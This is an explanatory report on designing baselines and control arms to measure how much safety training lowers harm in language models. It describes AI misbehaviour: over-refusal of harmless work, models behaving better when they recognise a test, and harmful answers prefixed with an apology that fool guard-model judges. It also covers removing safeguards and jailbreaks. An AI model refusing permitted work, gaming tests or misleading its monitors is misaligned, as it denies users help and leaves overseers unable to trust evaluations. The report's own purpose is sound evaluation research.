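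Assistant training can teach the same behaviour. Bianchi and colleagues studied MPT-7b-chat, an assistant whose training data included a well-known collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. It often responded to harmful instructions by saying that it did not understand the question and asking the user to rephrase it, rather than refusing. Such replies were common in the training data, so the model may have copied them even though it understood the instructions.

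An incompetent refusal is safe while the model keeps responding that way. But if the model really lacks the ability to help, a more capable model trained on similar data may understand the request and comply. A tester who used the weaker model as a baseline would then underestimate how much harm the stronger one would do without safety training, and therefore how much the training contributes. Judges should therefore record whether a model declined because a request was harmful, claimed not to understand it, or wrote nonsense.

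### Base models in 2025 and 2026

More recent base models range from refusing almost nothing to refusing almost everything. One, mentioned earlier, refused 97.5% of direct harmful requests. The OLMo base model refused far less. OLMo's developer publishes a model from each stage of training, and *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared them on 60 harmful prompts. The base model refused few of the prompts, while the models from all four later stages refused nearly all of them. The result on these prompts would therefore depend on which stage was used as the baseline. The finished model refused far more of them than the base model did, but almost no more than the model from the first stage after pretraining.

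OLMo's base model was less compliant in a different kind of test. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) asked models questions about culture, some on sensitive subjects. The 32-billion-parameter base model refused 20.5% of the questions, and its refusal rate rose with further training. The questions were not harmful requests, so the two results do not conflict, but neither rate can be used in place of the other.

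Harm rates vary as widely as refusal rates. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote collections of harmful requests as unfinished texts, because base models are better at continuing a text than at answering a question. Their own ordinary base model gave harmful continuations for 44% of these texts. *Beyond Safe Data* used a test set of the same name, and its ordinary base model had the 9.89% harm rate mentioned earlier. The models, and perhaps the judging, were different. A safety measure that reduced harm to 5% would seem to remove 39 percentage points from the first baseline and about 5 from the second. A tester therefore has to measure the base model that the treated model came from, rather than use a baseline from another study.

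### Models with their safeguards removed

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared finished open-weight models with copies whose safeguards they had removed. Their main case study covered five Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They measured how often each model complied with dangerous requests about biological weapons, and tested its knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions related to the same subject.

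The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, although one with 70 billion parameters complied much more often. Versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions hardly differed between the two versions, rising from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. The safeguards had made the models less willing to share their knowledge but had not removed it.

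To combine these results, Dombrowski and colleagues defined a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on the knowledge questions × compliance with dangerous requests.

The safety gap is the difference between this score without safeguards and with them. Suppose safeguards reduce compliance from 95% to 5% in two models. If the smaller model is 55% accurate, its score falls from about 0.52 to 0.03, a gap of 0.49. If the larger model is 85% accurate, its score falls from about 0.81 to 0.04, a gap of 0.77. The larger model has a wider gap, even though both refuse equally often, because it has more knowledge for the safeguards to block. The measured gap widened with model size in both the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families.

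The score is only a rough guide to real danger. Each knowledge question has four possible answers, so a model that guessed every time would have an accuracy of about 25%, and with 95% compliance it would score 0.24. The researchers also noted that a model may be worse at answering truly dangerous questions than harmless ones on the same subject, which would make the score too high.

The gap between the stripped model and the finished one can be larger than the effect of safety training. Removing safeguards can also remove refusals that the model learned in pretraining, as happened when Kissane and colleagues suppressed refusal in models that had never had chat training. If a base model already refuses 48% of requests and the stripped model refuses 5%, safety training did not produce the whole gap.

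Damage to the stripped model can make the gap too small, because a damaged model may give less useful answers to dangerous requests than an undamaged model without safety training would. One of the two removal methods reduced the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, while the other had little effect. This damage did not show up in the multiple-choice results, so testers should also check a stripped model's written answers before using it as a baseline.

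### One treated model, five effects

Suppose a finished model has a harm rate of 0.5%, as in the running example, and testers compare it with five baselines using the same prompts and judge. The rates in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Its harm rate | Apparent reduction | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model with safeguards removed | 90% | 89.5 points | How much harm becomes possible if someone removes the safeguards |
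| Helpful-only model | 80% | 79.5 points | How much safer the model is than one that does whatever users ask |
| Base model | 5% | 4.5 points | What assistant and safety training did together |
| Assistant trained without safety data | 1% | 0.5 points | What the safety data added |
| Previous release | 0.5% | 0 points | Whether users are safer than before |

All five reductions are correct, but only the comparison with the assistant trained without safety data supports the claim that safety training made the model safer. The 89.5-point reduction overstates the effect of safety training because it includes refusals that the model would have made anyway, and the reduction of zero could understate it if the previous release had the same safety training.

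The baseline should be the model as it would have been without the measure under test. If a company adds a new refusal method to a model that already has safety training, the baseline should keep that training, even if it makes the model very safe. The company can also compare the baseline's harm rate with the rate it accepts to see whether it needs the new method. If the decision is whether to publish a model's weights, a version with its safeguards removed is more relevant, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

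### When the safety work happens in pretraining

Some developers try to make a model safer by changing its pretraining data. The base model has then already received the safety measure, so neither it nor an assistant built from it without safety data can serve as the untreated baseline. An untreated version exists only if the developer also trained a model on the unchanged data.

Researchers can create a baseline by pretraining two models from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models to test whether removing certain biology texts would keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. One model trained on the unfiltered data. For another, a strict filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9% from a shorter final stage. The filtered model read some of the remaining text more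 than once, so that both models trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It had much less of the targeted knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Because the unfiltered model had the same design and amount of training, it is good evidence of what the filtered model would have learned without the filter.

Even with a matched untreated model, the size of the effect depends on when testers compare the two models. Maini and colleagues pretrained one model with 1.7 billion parameters on ordinary web text and another on data in which they had rewritten harmful passages, added examples of refusals and moral education, and tagged unsafe content. They gave both models assistant and safety training, and then trained them on school mathematics.

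| Point of comparison | Harm rate, ordinary pretraining | Harm rate, safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44% | 11% |
| After assistant and safety training | near 0% | near 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | 38.8% | about 8% |

The safety pretraining reduced harm by 33 points in the base model, and by about 30 points after the mathematics training had undone much of the safety of the model without it. A tester who compared only the finished assistants would have concluded that it did nothing. We can compare the two models within each row but not the rates across rows, because the first row used unfinished texts and the others used direct requests.

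In the same study, the measured benefit of even one ingredient of the pretraining data depends on the baseline. Maini and colleagues measured harm after the mathematics training for models with different pretraining data. The harm rate was 38.8% for the model trained on ordinary web text and 43.8% for a model trained on only the safest text, perhaps because the safest text didn't show how to deal with dangerous subjects. Adding rewritten versions of less safe text brought the rate down to 33.6%. Compared with leaving the less safe text out, which is the relevant baseline for a developer who already filters out unsafe text, the rewritten text reduced the harm rate by 10.2 points. Compared with using the original text, which is the baseline for a developer who currently uses everything, it reduced the rate by only 5.2 points.

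Pretraining a large model is so expensive that few developers will do it twice to get a baseline. They can instead train pairs of small models, with and without the changes to the pretraining data, and assume that the effect carries over to the large model. But the models in these two studies were far smaller than the largest Llama-3 model, and neither study tested that assumption. Without such evidence, a developer can still measure how safe the large model is and how much its later safety training added, but not how much of its safety comes from the data changes.

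## What control arms isolate the effect of safety training?

An assistant trained without safety data is the right baseline for a claim about safety data, but it often differs from the treated model in other ways. The treated model may have had more training, on text of a particular length and style, and the results of any training run vary by chance. Each of these could change the harm rate even if the safety content had no effect. Testers therefore add control arms, which are versions of the model that go through the same procedure without the component under test, and each arm rules out a different alternative explanation.

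### No further training

The easiest control arm to run is the untreated model, tested a second time with the same prompts, settings and judge. It shows how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this control to study whether models get better at mathematics by training on their own answers. It put a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as the trained copies. On 200 problems, with one answer per problem, the frozen copy seemed to lose the ability to solve 9 problems and to learn to solve 6 others. If a trained model had produced these figures, a reader might have concluded that training made it lose more abilities than it gained.

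The researchers had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable next word, so two runs should give the same answer. But servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding in the last decimal place. That can reverse the choice between two almost equally probable words. In one geometry problem, the two answers were identical for 1,523 characters, then diverged and ended at 180 and 120 degrees. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between two passes. When the researchers sent the requests one at a time, only 4 changed, so batching was the main cause but not the only one.

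Refusals are unstable in the same way. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models' decisions to refuse or comply flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. So a tester who counts the responses that went from harmful to safe after safety training will include some that would have changed without it.

Sampling each problem many times removed most of the false changes. Xu and colleagues collected 128 answers per problem and counted a problem as gained or lost only if its share of correct answers clearly crossed 50%. By this measure, the frozen copy lost one problem and gained none.

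Rare outcomes could still be mistaken for effects of training. The researchers also tested whether training enabled a model to solve problems it had never solved before. At first, they counted a problem as newly solved if the model gave no correct answers in 128 attempts before training and at least one afterwards. By this rule, the frozen copy newly solved 7 of 25 competition problems. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven. However, each experiment had begun with a separate evaluation of the untrained model, and the 11 evaluations gave 110 before-and-after comparisons. Across these, 5.8% of the unsolved problems still passed the stricter rule.

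They therefore pooled the 11 evaluations of the untrained model into one baseline of 1,408 answers per problem. They compared each trained model's count of correct answers with this baseline, using a statistical test that corrects for the number of problems. To check the test, they held out each of the 11 evaluations in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model. The test found no improvement in any of the 11 cases.

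Safety testers face the same difficulty with rare harms. A prompt that produces harmful output 1% of the time will produce none in 128 trials about 28% of the time. A tester who lists the prompts that seemed to start producing harmful output after some change will therefore include some that could produce it all along.

*Phantom Gains* also contains a false alarm about safety. In a test with 10 harmful requests, the refusal rate seemed to fall by 10 percentage points during self-training, in line with other reports that such training erodes safety. With 50 requests, the fall disappeared. The researchers then ran the 50-request test three times on the same stored models. For one training method, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the middle result was statistically significant. They concluded only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points. A test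 this small could just as easily have produced a false improvement. A later section covers how many trials a tester needs.

Some changes in the trained models are far too large to come from the testing procedure alone. On a larger set of 1,163 problems of borderline difficulty, a frozen copy typically lost 8 problems, while two of the trained models lost 106 and 88.

### Sham training

The frozen copy cannot show what would have happened if the model had received some other training. Testing that requires sham training, which matches the safety training in amount and form but leaves out the safety content. Sham surgery similarly copies an operation but leaves out the step that is supposed to heal.

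Take the earlier training set, which paired 80 harmful requests with eight short refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. A sham version could replace the harmful requests with 80 more harmless ones, whose answers are as short as the refusals and use equally few opening phrases. The sham-trained model would go through this set as often as the treated model did, with the same settings. The total change then splits into two parts:

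treated − untreated = (treated − sham) + (sham − untreated),

where each term is a harm rate. Suppose the harm rate is 1% in the untreated model, 0.8% after sham training and 0.5% after safety training. Of the reduction of 0.5 points, 0.2 came from further training of this kind and 0.3 from the safety content.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used an arm close to sham training to study how ordinary further training makes a model less safe. They trained small models on general questions with human-written answers, from which other researchers had removed anything related to safety. The trained models complied with substantially more of 440 unsafe instructions than the originals did. To test whether the new content or the training process was responsible, the researchers had one model, Llama-3.2-1B, answer the same questions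 and then trained it on its own answers. The procedure was identical, but the model had little new to learn. It then complied with only slightly more unsafe instructions than the original model, and many fewer than after training on the human-written answers. The harm therefore came mainly from the content or format of the human-written answers.

If ordinary training makes models less safe, safety examples may have to offset that loss before they show any net benefit. Suppose the sham-trained model's harm rate is 3% instead of 0.8%. The treated model is still 0.5 points safer than the untreated one, but the safety content has reduced the harm rate by 2.5 points compared with the same amount of other training. A developer deciding whether to run the training at all needs the 0.5-point figure, while one who will train the model further anyway and is deciding whether to include safety examples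 needs the 2.5-point figure.

A sham arm that trains an already mostly safe model on its own answers should use harmless prompts. If the model refuses nearly all harmful requests, its answers to them would be mostly refusals, and training on those would be a form of safety training. *ThinkSafe* (2026), for example, uses refusals that a model generates itself as a safety measure.

The safety answers and the sham answers also have to match in form. *Refuse without Refusal* trained models on explanations of why requests were harmful, with no statement of refusal, and then repeated the training with "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every response. The phrase has nothing to do with safety, yet the models trained with it refused harmless requests more often. If the safety answers all began the same way and the sham answers began in many ways, a tester could not separate the effect of the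 fixed opening from that of the safety content.

The variety of responses in each arm also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tried to compare training on ordinary answers with training on refusals, but the ordinary arm had 1,000 different responses, while the two refusal arms had 1 and 154. The comparison failed because training on refusals made the model refuse indiscriminately, which earns a perfect score on any measure of harm. The study recommends making the refusals as varied as the answers or mixing ordinary examples into the refusal arms.

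Researchers can use the same approach to isolate one ingredient of safety training. *Beyond Creed* (2026) studied training examples in which a model justifies its refusals by citing a creed that is part of its identity. A matched arm with closely similar refusals and reasons, but no creed or identity claims, performed better on safety than the plain creed version, so the benefit did not depend on the creed. *ThinkSafe* tested the effect of the amount of data. Its main comparison trained rival methods on their original datasets, which differed in size, so the researchers also retrained the rival with the smallest dataset on the prompts used for ThinkSafe. The average harm rate was 11.50% for the rival and 4.50% for ThinkSafe, so a larger training set could not explain the advantage.

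### Several doses

If safety content lowers the harm rate, more of it should usually lower the rate further, up to a point. A tester can check this by training several models with different amounts of safety content. A steady decline across four or five amounts is harder to attribute to an accident in one training run than a difference between two models.

In Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, the models with more safety examples also had slightly more training. A tester can avoid this by replacing sham examples with safety examples while keeping the total number of examples fixed. If every arm had 2,000 examples, the arms could include 0, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples, and the arm with none would serve as the sham arm.

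*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a study of a small Brazilian Portuguese model, shows how easily the amount of training data can be confounded with its composition. It kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples fixed and raised the share of general data from 10% to 60% by adding more of it, so the training set also grew from about 2,000 examples to more than 4,500. The study trained only one model at each of the six shares and tested it on sets of 16 and 34 items. The results changed direction at 60%, which the study acknowledges could be a real effect or noise.

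A stronger design also includes an arm trained on content that should push the result the other way. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text about AI to models' pretraining data and measured how often the resulting base models gave misaligned answers (ones that conflict with what people want from AI). On one of its two measures, the rate was 44.7% without any added text. With text that portrayed AI as aligned, it fell to between 0.9% and 9.2%, depending on the stage at which the researchers added the text. With text that portrayed AI as misaligned, it rose to between 50.8% and 73.5%. Since the two kinds of text moved the rate in opposite directions, the effect depended on how the text portrayed AI and didn't come simply from adding more text about AI.

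A safety measure can have an effect even if its dose-response curve is irregular. A small dose may achieve everything the measure can, so that larger doses add nothing. This is especially likely if the untreated model is already safe. More training can also make a model less safe. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that longer training on its safety examples could reduce over-refusal while increasing compliance with harmful requests.

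### Repeating the training

Two models trained on the same data with the same settings usually differ because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A computer generates these choices from a starting number called a seed. If a tester trains only one treated model and one sham-trained model, chance differences between seeds could produce the whole difference in their behaviour.

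Fraser and colleagues trained five models with different seeds for each combination of model and data. In the most extreme case, a model trained with one seed complied with 73% of unsafe instructions, while a model given the same training with another seed complied with 82%. Some of that gap may come from chance in the responses. *Safety for Whom?* compared two seeds for each of three training methods and found that the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests differed between seeds by up to 2.3 percentage points, and over-refusal by up to 8. Seeds may change the rate by fewer percentage points when harm is very rare, but a tester would need to show this before trusting a fall from 1% to 0.5% in one pair of models.

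Testing more prompts does not solve this problem. Suppose a tester trains k models in one arm and runs n trials on each. The variance of the arm's average harm rate is roughly

σ²(runs)/k + σ²(trials)/(k × n),

where the first variance describes how the models' true harm rates differ from run to run and the second describes how outcomes vary from trial to trial within one model. More trials shrink only the second term. If the true harm rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, then with one run per arm the difference between two arms has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points from this source alone. This is nearly as large as the 0.5-point effect in the running example, even with a million prompts. Five runs per arm reduce it to about 0.19 points.

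*Phantom Gains* shows how much these two kinds of uncertainty can differ. For one self-training method, it reports how many problems a model lost for each one it gained. Resampling the problems for a single trained model gave a range of 0.46 to 0.79 for this ratio, while training models with three different seeds gave 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33. The first seed alone would have suggested that the method gains more problems than it loses, but the other two suggested the reverse.

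Testing a claim about a training method therefore requires training several models. Such a claim covers models that nobody has trained yet, and a thousand prompts sent to one model are still evidence from only one training run. A company that claims only that the model it is about to release is safer than another particular model can test those two on enough prompts, without retraining either. The same is true of a claim about a filter or system prompt added to a finished model.

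How far the claim extends depends on which parts of training the tester repeats. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They used 25 sets of pretraining data, three pretraining runs on each set, and two seeds for the assistant and safety training, which was otherwise the same for every model. They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that use a disguise or trick to make a harmful request.

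The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the later training for 19%. These shares are uncertain (the last could be from 11% to 37%), but they suggest that repeating only the safety training leaves out much of the variation. Results from a single base model may not hold for another, even one pretrained on the same data.

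Which jailbreaks worked depended even more on the pretraining run. Two models that shared a run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and different data lowered it only to 0.779. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the seed for later training, but in 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. A safety measure tested against the most effective jailbreaks for one model may therefore face different ones in another model.

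Every arm can start from an exact copy of the same model and receive the same prompts, so testers do not need random assignment to balance the arms, as doctors do with patients. Random choice still helps when ordering the training data, selecting examples for each dose, setting the training seeds, and drawing test prompts from a larger pool. Human judges should see the responses in random order without knowing which arm produced them.

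Using the same seed in every arm does not remove chance. Chang and colleagues twice repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, starting weights and data order, but on their own hardware. The failures of the original and the two new models matched one another barely more closely than if the seeds had been different. Short safety training may be easier to reproduce than a whole pretraining run, but each arm still needs repeated runs, even with a shared seed.

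### OpenAI's comparison of two kinds of safety training

In August 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of two ways to train its models for safety. Its earlier method, refusal training, taught a model to decide whether a request was harmful, then either comply fully or refuse. This worked badly when the user's intentions were unclear. For example, its reasoning model o3 answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused to give the same information when the wording made the purpose sound more sinister.

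The new method, safe-completion training, judges the response instead of the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

The model gets the most reward by giving as much help as the rules allow. A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful, because its safety score is zero, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful.

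The researchers compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two pairs of models. The controlled pair used a set-up similar to that of OpenAI's o4-mini. Both models had the same architecture, pretraining data, other assistant training and amount of safety training, and were intended to differ only in the safety-training method. The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. These two also differed in architecture, training data and general ability.

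An automated grader judged four responses per model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer on every type of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

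Human reviewers then judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They did not know which model had written each response and had not seen OpenAI's content policy.

| Pair | Model | Responses rated safe | How often reviewers found it more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| Production | o3 | 85% | 32% |
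| Production | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is good evidence that the switch in training made the model more helpful without making it less safe overall. The evidence that it made the model safer is weaker. Yuan and colleagues describe the two safety rates as matching, although the safe-completion model's average on the reviewers' finer four-point scale was slightly but statistically significantly higher. That result applies only to the two models rated. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so we don't know whether two models trained by the same method would often differ by 3 points.

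The production pair shows that GPT-5 Thinking is safer than o3, at least on prompts like these, but not how much of the improvement came from safe-completion training. We also cannot attribute 3 of the 5 points to the training and the other 2 to everything else, because the training may have a larger or smaller effect in a more capable model.

On 620 prompts about biological risks, the two controlled models were equally safe, while GPT-5 Thinking was substantially safer than o3. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses, 14.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method suits stronger models particularly well. They may be right, but GPT-5 Thinking could also have been safer for other reasons, and researchers would need a controlled pair at its level of ability to tell.

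Neither pair includes an untreated model. In the controlled pair, reviewers rated 13% of responses unsafe after one treatment and 10% after the other. Without safety training, the same model might have given unsafe responses 14% of the time, in which case both treatments did very little, or 60% of the time, in which case both did a great deal. A third model with the same set-up, but with sham training in place of safety training, would distinguish these possibilities. A claim about how much safety training contributes would require that third model, although OpenAI did not need it to choose between its two methods.

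Safe-completion training used both different example responses and a different reward, so the comparison does not show which made the difference.

### Six objectives with the same data

An experiment can test the training objective, which is the formula that training tries to minimise or maximise. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives while keeping the starting model, subject matter, training settings and number of training tokens the same. They trained models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then measured how often five kinds of jailbreak succeeded. The training was meant to improve the models at these subjects, so the experiment tested how well each objective preserved existing safety.

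Standard supervised training makes the given answer more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines the two approaches. A fourth objective penalises large departures from the model's original behaviour. The other two objectives add labels or instructions to the prompts during training.

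Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the choice of training objective made little difference after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training but a large one after several hundred thousand, so a test with only a small amount of training would have missed it. Jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained with ORPO on 800,000 tokens of school mathematics.

The averages for the six objectives only partly support this account. Across all amounts of mathematics training, ORPO had the lowest average success rate, at 6.8%. But standard training and DPO, which according to the paper became vulnerable fastest, had the next lowest averages, at 8.5% and 9.1%. The penalty for moving away from the original behaviour, which supposedly limited the damage, had the highest, at 11.5%. If all six objectives start out alike and standard training then deteriorates fastest,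 it should not have one of the best averages. For law and cybersecurity, the six averages were within 1.2 points of each other, with margins of error of 1.7 to 1.9 points.

The data also differed slightly. DPO and ORPO compare a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the researchers included unsafe responses among the rejected answers, so these two objectives gave the model information about safety that standard training did not. That information could partly explain ORPO's advantage in mathematics, but it cannot be sufficient on its own, because DPO used it too and did worse. An arm with harmless but incorrect rejected answers would help to separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the safety content.

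### Putting the arms together

A full experiment on safety training could include an untreated model, sham training and three doses of safety training, with five seeds for each trained arm. That makes 20 training runs, which are affordable when each uses a few hundred or a few thousand examples. *Phantom Gains* trained small add-ons to a model instead of changing all its weights. Its frozen control with repeated sampling cost $27, and its additional seeds cost $282. Developers of a large model may be able to afford only part of this design.

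All the arms share the same prompts and judge, so these controls do not rule out a flaw in the test, such as a model behaving better because it recognises that it is being tested. The table lists what each arm contributes, and its last row is the design of OpenAI's controlled pair.

| Arm | What it holds fixed | What it rules out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Model, prompts, settings and judge | Changes that come from the testing procedure or from chance in the responses | More testing, but no training |
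| Sham training | Starting model, and the amount and form of training | An effect of further training regardless of its safety content | One training run per seed |
| Several doses of safety training | Starting model and total amount of training | A one-off difference unrelated to the amount of safety content | One training run per dose and seed |
| Repeats with different seeds | Data, amount of training and settings | A lucky or unlucky training run | Multiplies the number of training runs in every trained arm |
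| Another kind of safety training | Starting model, other training and amount of safety training | The possibility that the other kind would have done just as well | One training run per seed, plus a second set of safety data |

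## What else could explain a fall in measured harm?

Even when control arms show that a safety measure lowered the measured harm rate, the model may not be safer in a useful way, or safer at all. The measure may have made the model refuse everything, or made it less able to help anyone. It may also have left the harm unchanged while misleading the judge or helping the model recognise a test. Without a control arm, as is often the case for products already in use, something else that changed in the same period may have caused the fall in measured harm.

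### Refusing everything

Measured harm can also fall because a model refuses more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Refusing every request would bring the harm rate to zero, and refusing a random half would cut it from 1% to 0.5%, the same fall as in the running example. A comparison with sham training would not expose this problem, because the safety content did cause the fall. Testers can detect it by sending harmless requests to both models and comparing how often each one refuses.

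Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of over-refusal in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They took an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that refused very little and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals, along with about 22,000 ordinary instructions paired with normal answers. Compliance with the 330 harmful requests in the public HEx-PHI collection fell from 84.55% to zero. But the model also refused 95.75% of school mathematics problems, up from none, and 99.1% of database questions, up from 0.8%.

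The researchers traced this to harmless wording in the harmful requests. One request was for a way to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents. Without the harmful parts, it becomes a request for a legal way to retrieve documents from a filing cabinet. The original model refused 3.63% of such cleaned-up requests, but after training that gave refusals a weight of 20%, it refused 71.37%. Refusals fell to 45.38% when the researchers rewrote the cleaned-up requests to be less like the training examples, so the model was responding partly to their similarity to those examples.

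Xue and colleagues then replaced the 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless ones derived from the harmful requests. The model refused 0.99% of the mathematics problems and still complied with only 2.12% of the HEx-PHI requests. Harmful compliance could therefore fall by nearly as much while the model refused almost none of the mathematics problems.

Testing with mathematics problems can also miss over-refusal. When the researchers trained the same model by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for suitable responses) and used the ordinary instructions, it refused no mathematics problems but refused 98.48% of a set of harmless prompts that strong models often mistake for harmful ones. Testers therefore need harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones in subject and wording, as well as ordinary requests.

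Checking how often a model refuses harmless requests is also useful when harm rises. In *Safety Offset Learning*, further training made a model less safe, but its refusal rate on 200 ordinary instructions went from 3.0% to 3.5%, so it had not simply become more willing to answer everything.

Testers can estimate how much of a fall in harm indiscriminate refusal could explain. Suppose the harm rate falls from 1% to 0.5% while refusals of harmless lookalike prompts rise from 2% to 4%. The model now refuses about 2% of the lookalikes it used to answer. If it refused the same share of the requests that used to produce harmful outputs, the harm rate would fall only to 0.98%, so indiscriminate refusal could not explain the fall to 0.5%. If refusals of the lookalikes rose to 51% instead, the model would refuse half of those it used to answer, and indiscriminate refusal could explain the whole fall.

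### Losing the ability to help

A measure that damages a model can seem to improve its safety. If the model writes nonsense, it cannot give useful instructions for causing harm, and a judge that looks for harmful content should rate the nonsense as safe.

Automated judges can also make the opposite mistake and overstate harm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* trained small models on several tasks, including science questions with one-letter answers. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these letters unsafe. After this training, the measured harm rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 27.01% to 48.74%. According to the paper, the judge is unreliable on such answers.

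When the judge mislabels meaningless answers as harmful, a safety measure can look better than it is. The study also tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the changes made by further training to preserve a model's safety. On the science questions, the safest SafeLoRA version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a harm rate of 3.06%, compared with 10.65% after ordinary training. But SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent, so the harm rate may have fallen partly because the judge had fewer meaningless answers to mislabel.

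In another comparison, the safest model was also less capable. After ordinary training on school mathematics, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 68.46% of the test problems and had a harm rate of 6.93%. The safest SafeLoRA version had a harm rate of 2.50% but solved only 49.73%, not much more than the 45.94% the model solved before that training. Another SafeLoRA version solved 67.78% with a harm rate of 3.18%, so most of the reduction in harm required almost no loss of mathematical ability.

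A tester should compare treated and untreated models on useful tasks, including some that require written answers. The Qwen model's accuracy on the science questions rose from 78.15% to 86.89% after the same training that led to one-letter replies elsewhere, so the problem did not show up in the accuracy score. The study recommends reporting perplexity as well, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. High perplexity suggests that the answers are incoherent, but someone should read a sample to confirm this.

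### Misleading the judge

Even when the outputs are coherent, the measured harm rate depends on two kinds of error by the judge:

measured harm rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f,

where h is the true harm rate, s is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe outputs that it wrongly calls harmful. A safety measure can lower the measured rate by lowering s, even if h stays the same.

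Polite refusal phrases can lower measured harm. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard models, language models that classify prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. Some were trained on data in which responses with refusal wording were almost always labelled harmless. In one training set, WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests had that label. A guard model could therefore learn to look for an apology instead of checking what came after it.

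The researchers added a refusal phrase to the beginning of each of 282 harmful responses, leaving the harmful content in place. At least one of three phrases changed the verdict of the guard model WildGuard-7B from harmful to harmless for 37.72% of the responses. Three control sentences without a refusal, including one about the capital of France, did so for only 0.71%. More complete refusals had a larger effect. "I cannot" changed 4.63% of the verdicts, while "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" changed 37.72%.

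Suppose a safety measure teaches a model to begin every harmful response with that apology and then give the same harmful information as before. WildGuard-7B caught 67.38% of the harmful responses in their original form. Subtracting the verdicts that the apology changed leaves about 30%. If the true harm rate is 1% and the judge makes no other errors, the measured rate falls by more than half, from about 0.67% to 0.30%, even though the safety measure prevented no harm.

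Some guard models don't have this weakness. Two models trained on data with more varied safe responses changed their verdicts on about 5% of the harmful responses, only slightly more than with the control sentences. A tester can measure this weakness in a judge by adding refusal phrases to responses that people have already judged harmful.

When harm is rare, a judge's false positives can make a real improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge catches every harmful output but also flags 1% of safe ones. If the true harm rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the measured rate falls from 1.99% to about 1.50%, a drop of about a quarter even though true harm fell by half.

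People should therefore check a sample of outputs from each arm, including outputs that the judge labelled safe, and estimate s and f separately for each arm. A second automated judge helps only if it does not make the same mistakes. In the study of SafeLoRA, two judges gave opposite trends for the small Llama model. As training continued, its measured harm rate fell while its measured compliance with harmful requests rose. The tester has to decide beforehand whether the safety claim is about harm or compliance.

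### Recognising the test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness can reduce measured harm without reducing harm in ordinary use. Suppose a model is always safe when it recognises a test and has a harm rate of 1.25% when it does not. If the untreated model recognises 20% of the tests, its measured harm rate is 0.8 × 1.25% = 1%. If the treated model recognises 60% of them, its measured harm rate is 0.4 × 1.25% = 0.5%. Measured harm has halved, but the harm rate in ordinary use would still be 1.25%.

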